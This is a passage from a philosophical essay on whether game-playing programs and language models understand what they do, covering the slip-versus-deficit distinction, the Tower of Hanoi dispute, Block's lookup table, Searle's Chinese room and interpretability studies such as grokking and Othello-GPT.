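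In a related experiment, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where experts looked. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were searching for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had.

These players could find a three-move mate, but missed it because something interfered. So the first premise of Penrose's argument is false as stated. A more plausible version is that anyone who understands chess sees the right move *if nothing interferes*. Someone who uses this version against a program also has to show that nothing interfered with the program.

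### Competence and performance

Linguists usually describe this situation with Noam Chomsky's distinction, from *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. The sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but most people lose track of it. With a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died.

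People have long used this distinction against neural networks, arguing that a network copies human performance without acquiring the competence behind it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this dismissal may be premature. Researchers can control what a language model learns from and alter its internal states, so they can test whether it has acquired grammatical structure instead of assuming it has not.

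The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that machines deserve the same allowance as people, and that a comparison is unfair if only one side faces a constraint. For example, some image-recognition systems confidently label pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people. People were free to call the pictures meaningless, but the machines had to choose a label. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had given, they guessed right far more often than chance, so the labels are weaker evidence than they seem that the systems see nothing the way people do.

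In their work on anthropocentric bias, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways to underrate a language model. The first is to overlook a side condition that makes the model fail at a task it is competent to do. For instance, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to answer questions about grammar as well as its grasp of grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence avoids this extra demand, and models often do better that way. The second is to deny that a model's method is real competence merely because people do the task differently.

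If a defender may blame every failure on interference, no failure can count against a program. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin suggest a limit on this defence in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is hard to say what counts as trying for a chatbot, because a bad answer may result from the wording of the request. KataGo is an easier case because its training and its search both select moves for their chance of winning, so a defender can't explain the lost rings by saying that the program was trying to do something other than win.

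### Telling a slip from a deficit

A slip is a failure by a system that has the relevant ability, and a deficit is a lack of that ability. Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish them, but none is conclusive on its own.

An obvious way to check whether a blunder shows a lack of understanding is to see if more time helps. A person who miscounts in a hurry usually gets it right on a second try, but more search helps KataGo with rings only up to a point. Extra time can also hide a deficit. Someone who has never learned to multiply can work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, and a chess engine can sometimes use search to find a draw that its network does not recognise.

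Slips also tend to be scattered, whereas KataGo's errors cluster on rings so reliably that a human opponent can cause them on purpose. This is evidence of a deficit, but Bilalić and his colleagues could cause their players' errors on purpose too. Confidence is even weaker evidence. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win, but Kramnik presumably also felt safe. A confident error mostly shows how far people can rely on the system's own estimates.

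Changing one detail of the case is more revealing. The answer should change if the detail matters and otherwise stay the same. Monroe and Chalmers report an example where their network gets this right. In one game Leela trapped a white rook by advancing a pawn, and their network gives that move a probability of 37%. Removing White's pawn from a nearby square makes the trap fail, and the probability falls to under 5%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests changes that should not matter, such as mirroring the board, and gives examples where Leela's evaluation changes anyway.

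Zahavy and colleagues ran a similar test on the Penrose position, using a web version of Stockfish that was not at full strength. With one black bishop, Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw. With two or three, it evaluated the position as winning for Black, although the extra bishops cannot help Black. It was correct again when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but wrong when a fourth extra pawn was added. Its evaluation seems to have depended on how much extra material Black had rather than on whether the wall would hold.

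Small changes removed the error in both the chess experiments and KataGo's case, but only the chess result shows that the missing ability was there all along. Once the smothered mate was impossible, the players found the three-move mate they had missed before, so the familiar idea had been blocking an ability they already had. When Wang and colleagues opened a ring, they removed the feature that KataGo could not handle. Its better judgement afterwards shows only that it can assess open groups, which nobody doubted.

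The best evidence of understanding is whether a correction carries over to related cases. A player who has missed the three-move mate can follow it as soon as somebody points it out. By contrast, Hartston describes some early chess programs whose programmers had already accounted for completely blocked pawns, so he replaced one pawn in White's wall with a bishop. The programs took the rook with the bishop and lost in the same way. He says a person who had seen the first position would not fall for the second. Later examples are AlphaZero, which scored 2 out of 17 on the unfamiliar family of Penrose positions, and KataGo, which learned one family of rings at a time.

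This evidence suggests that KataGo has a real deficit in judging large rings. It also suggests that Deep Thought had one in judging pawn walls, so Penrose was probably right about that much.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The distinction between a slip and a deficit was also at the centre of an argument about language models in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution has

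M = 2^N − 1

moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. One model made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. Many readers took these results as proof that such models do not really reason.

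Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Listing every move for a large tower can exceed a model's output limit, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the models had scored zero for failing them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote correct ones. He later said that his reply was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but he was right that some of the puzzles were impossible.

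There is also a statistical reason why a long puzzle is a poor test of understanding. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

p^M.

With p = 0.999, the chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. So a model that makes one slip in a thousand moves would seem to lose the ability altogether when a few discs are added. Most people writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably slip too. But a constant slip rate does not explain why the models cut their reasoning short, or why one of them failed so early in the river-crossing puzzle.

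Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that answer length was no longer an obstacle. The models still struggled at around 8 discs, so output limits explained only part of the failure.

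Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system of language models had solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They gave the models the strategy and split the task into single moves, with several model calls voting on each one. Voting removes errors that vary between calls, but not errors that most calls share. The result therefore suggests that, for a single move with the strategy supplied, the models' remaining errors were mostly slips. It does not show that one model could choose the strategy and follow it unaided.

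Lawsen's request for a program has a similar limitation. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model might reproduce one without being able to work it out. A product that can also run the program it writes can solve a far larger tower than the ones Apple used, but it then relies on the tool for part of the solution. Judging by these experiments, some of the models' apparent failures were not failures at all, many were slips that built up over a long answer, and some probably came from a weakness in sustaining a plan.

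### From one kind of position to the whole game

If KataGo's trouble with rings is a deficit, then KataGo does not understand this kind of position. A critic needs another premise to conclude that it does not understand Go.

If understanding a game required understanding every kind of position in it, as the critic might say, hardly anyone would understand Go or chess. People also misjudge the two-headed dragon in Go at first, and grandmasters as well as engines had failed to solve one of the chess puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues used.

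A better argument is that some failures reveal how a system gets its other answers. Imagine a pupil who adds 23 and 45 correctly but says that 27 and 45 make 612. The pupil has added each column separately and written down both results. The same method gives the right answer for 23 and 45 because there is nothing to carry, so the mistake casts doubt on the earlier success. A pupil who knows how to carry but has forgotten what 7 and 5 make has a much smaller problem.

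KataGo could resemble either pupil. It might judge ordinary groups by an incorrect method that happens to give the right answers until a group closes into a ring, or it might understand ordinary groups and have a separate weakness with rings. We can't tell which from its lost games, because both would lead to the same wins and losses.

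## Why good behaviour may not be enough

Some philosophers would say that KataGo's understanding of Go consists entirely in how it has played and how it would play in every other position. On their view, how it arrives at its moves is an engineering question that has no bearing on whether it understands the game.

### Understanding as something one does

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this view its best-known form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule in one's head and then applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever start.

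Many of Ryle's examples come from chess. A boy who makes legal moves, avoids illegal ones and protests when his opponent cheats knows how to play even if he cannot state the rules, while a boy who can recite the rules but can't make the moves does not. In a 1945 lecture, Ryle imagined a clever player teaching a stupid one every maxim he could think of. The pupil memorises them all but still plays stupidly because he cannot apply them.

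Ryle thought that one good move was not enough to show skill. Suppose a drunk at the chessboard makes the only move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves are illegal or pointless, if he would be unlikely to play it again in a similar position, and if he could not say what it was for. They are judging what he would and could do, in effect his competence profile, and do not need to look for a hidden event in his mind.

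He also distinguished habit, in which each performance repeats the earlier ones, from intelligent practice, in which the person learns from them. By that standard, a fixed copy of KataGo does poorly, since it will lose to the same trick again and again without learning from the losses.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test based on conversation. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. One of his sample questions is a chess problem with a mate in one. Another asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player answers 105621 after about 30 seconds. The correct sum is 105721, so Turing evidently did not expect a successful player to be flawless.

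Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and proposed the imitation game to replace it. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the game, but he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could pass. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona.

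### Block's stored conversations

Judges in a Turing test can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) therefore strengthened the test before arguing against it. He removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever, so his argument also applies easily to understanding.

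Block then imagined a machine that has this capacity. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Step by step, the argument is:

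1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, every machine that has it is intelligent.
2. The stored-conversation machine has it.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore, the capacity is not enough, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

Block calls the view that it matters "psychologism". Ryle had rejected it outright.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Block says that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Someone watching only one of the games could not tell him from a grandmaster.

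Block objects to the machine's lack of sufficiently rich processing rather than to copying as such. He says in a note that a machine with the same table would be just as unintelligent if the table had come about by cosmic accident. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this richness is, but he does not require the processing to resemble ours, so Martians who talked and behaved like us but worked differently inside could still be intelligent.

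An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself put the number of stored conversations at around 10^1500. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed inputs of up to 500 characters and, after ruling out most of the gibberish, counted about 10^367 possibilities for a single turn. With 50 turns the total is

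(10^367)^50 = 10^18,350

McDermott gives a figure of about 10^17,500. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer if the claim is a definition. But according to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing offered no definition, and claimed only that if a machine in the actual world does well in the game, it thinks. A machine that cannot exist in the actual world is no counterexample to that claim. Sensible replies over a wide enough range can therefore be good evidence of intelligence, even if they are not the same thing as intelligence.

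The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition a condition that the system must produce its sensible replies without the amount of searching exploding as the task gets longer. Block pointed out that this concedes his conclusion, since the new condition is about what happens inside the system. He also asked whether the system must avoid the explosion or only delay it for long enough. Human brains may only delay it, in which case the stricter condition could exclude people.

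McDermott attacks the third premise. Suppose an ordinary program models a person well enough to talk for an hour, and we accept that it thinks. In an hour it can pass through only a finite number of states. Another program could work these out in advance, for every possible input, and store the replies in a table. The table would be a sped-up version of the original program, and McDermott argues that anyone who thinks the original has mental states should think the table has them too.

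A natural answer to this ingenious argument is that nothing in the table adds the numbers when the interrogator asks it for 347 + 702. The original program added them while the table was being built. Block and McDermott disagree about whether such earlier work counts as the table's own thinking.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Anyone defending this reply has to find a fault in conversations that Block selected because they make sense.

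### Tables that play perfect chess

A table like Block's already exists for a small part of chess. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. The programmer Ronald de Man designed the Syzygy tables, which volunteers extended to seven pieces in 2018. The tables cover over 400 trillion positions and take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives.

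The program that builds such a table works backwards from checkmate. It marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. To play, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best move. The tables also give the distance to the next capture or pawn move, so that the program makes progress in a won position. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves.

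In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early table of perfect chess moves to defend with a rook against the American grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a queen. Textbooks treat this ending as a win for the queen, but Browne failed at his first attempt to win within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending and later won with no moves to spare. If perfect play were enough for understanding, the table would have understood the ending better than Browne did, and hardly anyone would accept that.

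A defender of the ability-based account can ask for a wider test, as with the two falling-object programs. The chess table already stores every position with up to seven pieces, so none of those would be a new case. But suppose chess officials changed the rules so that stalemate counted as a win. Browne could work out which endings this affected, while the table would keep giving the old results until somebody rebuilt it. A wider test would not expose Block's machine, because it also stores a reply to every question about altered rules.

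Tablebases also support Block's remark that copying isn't the real problem. No grandmaster thought of the entries, and many of the winning moves baffle them, but a program can still look up those moves without understanding chess.

Chess endgame tables such as Syzygy also show how quickly look-up becomes impractical as the number of positions grows. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, so a table for the whole game would need about 10^42 bytes even if it stored them as compactly as Syzygy does. An opponent that plays the whole game well must therefore be using something other than look-up, and so must one that plays Go well, since Go has far more positions. Beckmann and Queloz note that sceptics about language models in effect treat the models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz reject this view because of mechanisms that researchers have found inside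 the models.

### The man in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Some programs of the time answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the answer is not in the story.

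Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand out, identifying each one only by its shape. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that he is handing out answers as good as a native speaker's.

1. In following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer running the program does.
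2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

According to Searle, a program has syntax, which is rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, which is what the symbols mean. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines, but he claimed that understanding must come from something besides the program, such as the causal powers of the brain or their equivalent. Block disagreed and held that some systems that work by handling symbols are intelligent.

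Many computer scientists replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would then contain the entire system but still not understand a word of Chinese.

That answer is less secure than it looks. In 1952 Turing played a game of chess by working through a program with pencil and paper, taking up to half an hour over each move. The program lost. Turing carried out every step, but the bad moves reflect the program's skill at chess, not his. Similarly, what the man can say in English about the Chinese stories may not show what the memorised program understands. Searle objected that his opponents' only reason to credit the program with understanding was its good answers, and whether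 good answers are enough was the question in dispute. He was right, so the example seems to support neither side.

Another group proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols he could not read. He also thought that adding causal contact with the world to the program meant giving up strong AI.

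A machine may have one kind of understanding and lack another. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) point out that a person can understand the word "door" by using it properly in sentences, by picking out a door, or by realising that someone who shouts "door!" while carrying a heavy load wants it opened. They argue that a language model trained only on text can acquire the first kind of understanding but not the second. A robot might acquire the second.

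The gap is narrower for Go. Hamburgers exist outside stories about them, but a liberty is only a relation between points and stones under the rules. Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a simulated game of Go is still a game of Go. He could still argue that the numbers in a Go program stand for stones only because people interpret them that way.

### Comprehension built from competences

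Dennett developed a more general reply to both arguments, most fully in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He thought that comprehension usually comes from competence, whereas people tend to assume the reverse, that a builder has to understand a design before making anything good. Natural selection produces competent animals without understanding anything, and Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what numbers are. In one of Dennett's examples, human lift operators once followed rules about stopping at floors and not overloading the car, and an automatic lift now does the same job without comprehending any of it.

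Dennett held that comprehension is made up of competences, no single one of which makes the difference. A chess player may be able to spot threats, notice that a plan has failed, explain a move to a pupil and adapt a familiar idea to a strange position. As the player gains such abilities and uses them to correct one another, the player comprehends more, and he thought comprehension required nothing else. On this view, it is no surprise that the man in the Chinese room understands no Chinese, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head does either.

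Dennett's account explains how a machine made of uncomprehending parts could understand something. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular machine does, because he doesn't list the abilities required. The account isn't purely behavioural either, since his proposed condition on Block's definition suggests that he, too, thought a lookup table could produce all the right outputs and still not qualify.

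### Understanding as conscious grasp

In the 1980 paper, Searle argued mostly from intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he tied intentionality to consciousness and claimed that only a being capable of conscious states can have thoughts about anything. If he is right, a system with no conscious experience understands nothing, whatever it can do.

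In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), David Bourget argues that conscious experience best explains the difference between believing something and fully grasping it. A person who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without fully grasping what that means. They could learn that tomatoes match fire engines, that red light has a long wavelength and much else, and something would apparently still be missing. An inability to draw all the right inferences therefore does not seem to explain the difference.

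The example works well for colour, but if somebody could count liberties, explain the count and cope with every new position, it is harder to see what experience they would lack. It is also unclear how much consciousness human understanding requires. A Go player still understands the game while asleep, so her understanding requires at most a capacity for conscious grasp. People can also feel vividly that they understand things they have got wrong.

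Turing discussed a version of this view from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* answers that nobody can be sure of other people's feelings either, so we should accept the test. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we accept other humans as thinking beings on sight, without questioning them first. That may be how we treat people, but it does not tell us how to decide whether a machine thinks.

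If understanding requires conscious grasp, a program's successes and failures can't show whether it understands, because neither is evidence that it is conscious. Defenders of the requirement would need separate evidence of consciousness. Similarly, Penrose's argument no longer depended on the blunder once he appealed to awareness.

### The table and KataGo

A tablebase program converts a position into an address and reads off what is stored there. KataGo does vastly more work. A version of its network with 40 blocks, each containing two convolutional layers with 256 channels, needs roughly

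3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 2 × 40 × 361 ≈ 17 billion

multiplications to evaluate a single position on a full-sized board, and about 70 trillion for a search of 4,096 visits. Yet the table never errs within its range, while KataGo can lose a group that a beginner would save.

None of the views above requires flawless behaviour for understanding. It is enough that Ryle's boy normally makes the right moves, and the player in Turing's example gets a sum wrong.

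Whether good behaviour is enough depends on the account of understanding. Ryle would probably accept it if the range were wide enough and the player kept learning, but Searle would not accept it at all. Block's argument seems to show that behaviour and understanding are different things, since a look-up table could in principle behave well without understanding anything. This matters less for Go than it may appear to, because no program could play the game by look-up alone.

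A program can do more than look up answers and still not understand why they are right. The amount of computation doesn't settle whether it understands them. Block imagined a computer that predicts a philosopher's every remark by tracking all the particles in the philosopher's body. He thought it would be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy. Similarly, a Go network could use 17 billion multiplications to carry out a method that counts the same liberties twice.

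## What pattern-matching is, and what trained networks have been found to do

People who deny that a program understands something often say that it is only matching patterns, meaning that it produces answers from regularities in past examples without using the structure that makes the answers right. But several different mechanisms go by that name, and some of them use part of the structure. Simple addition shows the range:

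| Mechanism | How it might answer 36 + 59 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Finds "36 + 59 = 95" in memory | Any sum not in memory |
| Word-sequence statistics | Picks the number that most often follows "+ 59 =" | Nearly everywhere |
| Heuristics (shortcuts that usually work) | Even plus odd is odd, 6 and 9 give a final 5, and the total is near 90 | Sums where the shortcuts conflict or leave several candidates |
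| Approximate algorithm | Adds column by column, but never carries past the tens | Sums that need a carry into the hundreds |
| General algorithm | Adds column by column and carries whenever necessary | Nowhere, apart from slips |

Block's imaginary conversation machine uses only stored answers. Word-sequence statistics are slightly more flexible, since a program can count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" and apply the result in a new text. Heuristics are harder to classify. A program that relies on the fact that an even and an odd number add up to an odd one uses some of the structure of addition, but not enough to get the answer. An approximate algorithm uses more of the structure of its problem. If Wu is right about KataGo, its way of counting liberties is an approximate algorithm, because it works for every group that does not close into a ring.

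These mechanisms can give the same answers on ordinary test questions. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a language model reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". A model called BERT scored almost as well as people on this test. One research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When the group changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

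### How a network learned to add on a circle

At the other end of the range, a small network has learned a general algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a "clock" with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing.

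The network soon got every training sum right but most of the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised a table of answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of its discoverers found it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

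Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the trained network was doing:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is 2π × k × a / 113, where k is a fixed whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines the angles A and B of the two numbers with the standard formulas

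   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Angles wrap round after a full turn, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores.

The last step is needed because a single circle separates the candidates poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 each score 0.998. If the five circles count equally, 13 scores 5 in total, while 12 and 14 each score about −2.

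Several tests support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything except those frequencies, its loss dropped by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions slightly worse.

Repeating this kind of removal throughout training shows when the method appeared. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it built up the circular method, but its performance on unseen sums hardly changed because the memorised answers still interfered. From 9,400 to 14,000 it lost the memorised answers, and its performance on unseen sums finally jumped.

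Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions, pushed the networks to drop the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without this or a similar penalty. With enough training data there was no delay, and performance on seen and unseen sums improved together.

Beckmann and Queloz regard the circular method as a clear case of principled understanding, the highest of their three levels. The network can handle new cases, since it never trained on 70% of the sums. But it would be more accurate to say that it grasps addition on this one clock, because all of those cases come from the same table. The network has no way to take in a number above 112, and it cannot switch to a clock with 100 numbers without retraining, whereas a pupil who understood modular addition could make that switch easily.

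Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms. A method can also look messy because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication appeared to use every possible frequency, which suggested a much less tidy method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, argues that this appearance came from the mathematical tool researchers had used. With a tool suited to multiplication, the paper finds that the network converts multiplication into addition.

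A clock with seven numbers shows the trick. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 on this clock:

3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

In arithmetic modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 and 6 can be multiplied by adding the exponents and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Anyone who concludes that a network has only a jumble of tricks should therefore ask whether another description would show them to be orderly.

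### Arithmetic by many small rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as one small part of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four such models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step.

To find the parts of the network involved, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the output of one component with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on the problems. In each layer that produces the answer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, accounted for most of that layer's contribution.

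Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer 158, but many rules each raise its score a little, and together they usually make it the highest.

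Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies throughout its training, switching off just 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules developed gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues did not find a different mechanism producing most of the answers at any stage, so nothing like grokking seems to have happened.

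They also found that the model gets some sums wrong because the rules that apply to them contribute slightly less to the correct answer. More rules applied to the failed sums, on average, than to the successful ones, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. A person looking at a failed sum would probably see nothing unusual about it.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the categories of rule themselves, so they may have missed a tidier description. The models they studied also treated numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark offered such a description for three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix and argued that they add by rotating it, much as the small network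 does with its circle.

The two accounts may be less opposed than they sound, because the neurons that respond to even numbers or last digits could be detecting positions on the helix. A collection of rules can also amount to a good algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates the total at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by 6, the answer is wrong by 10.

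### A board inside a language model

In arithmetic, it is hard to separate what a network represents from how it calculates. This is easier in a board game, because the board has a definite position that a network either tracks or doesn't. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

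The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", from 20 million games of random legal play. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games that began with that move, its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't relying on stored games.

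To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict a fact from another network's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong about the state of a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model.

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the numbers were left alone. Changing the numbers worked just as well for positions that could never arise in a legal game, so the model's moves depend on its representation of the board and not only on the list of moves.

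The first probes that worked were fairly complicated, which left room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a suitable program could find jet streams in a climate model's output, yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Part of their answer is that Othello-GPT's representation turned out to be simple. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe works if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. This makes sense because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the model represents the board from the perspective of the player to move. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the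 board.

Othello-GPT can't work out the board position by updating it after every move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game may be dozens of moves long. Later analysis suggests that it combines many local rules instead. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't carry over to similar squares elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because edge squares are more often legal late in the game.

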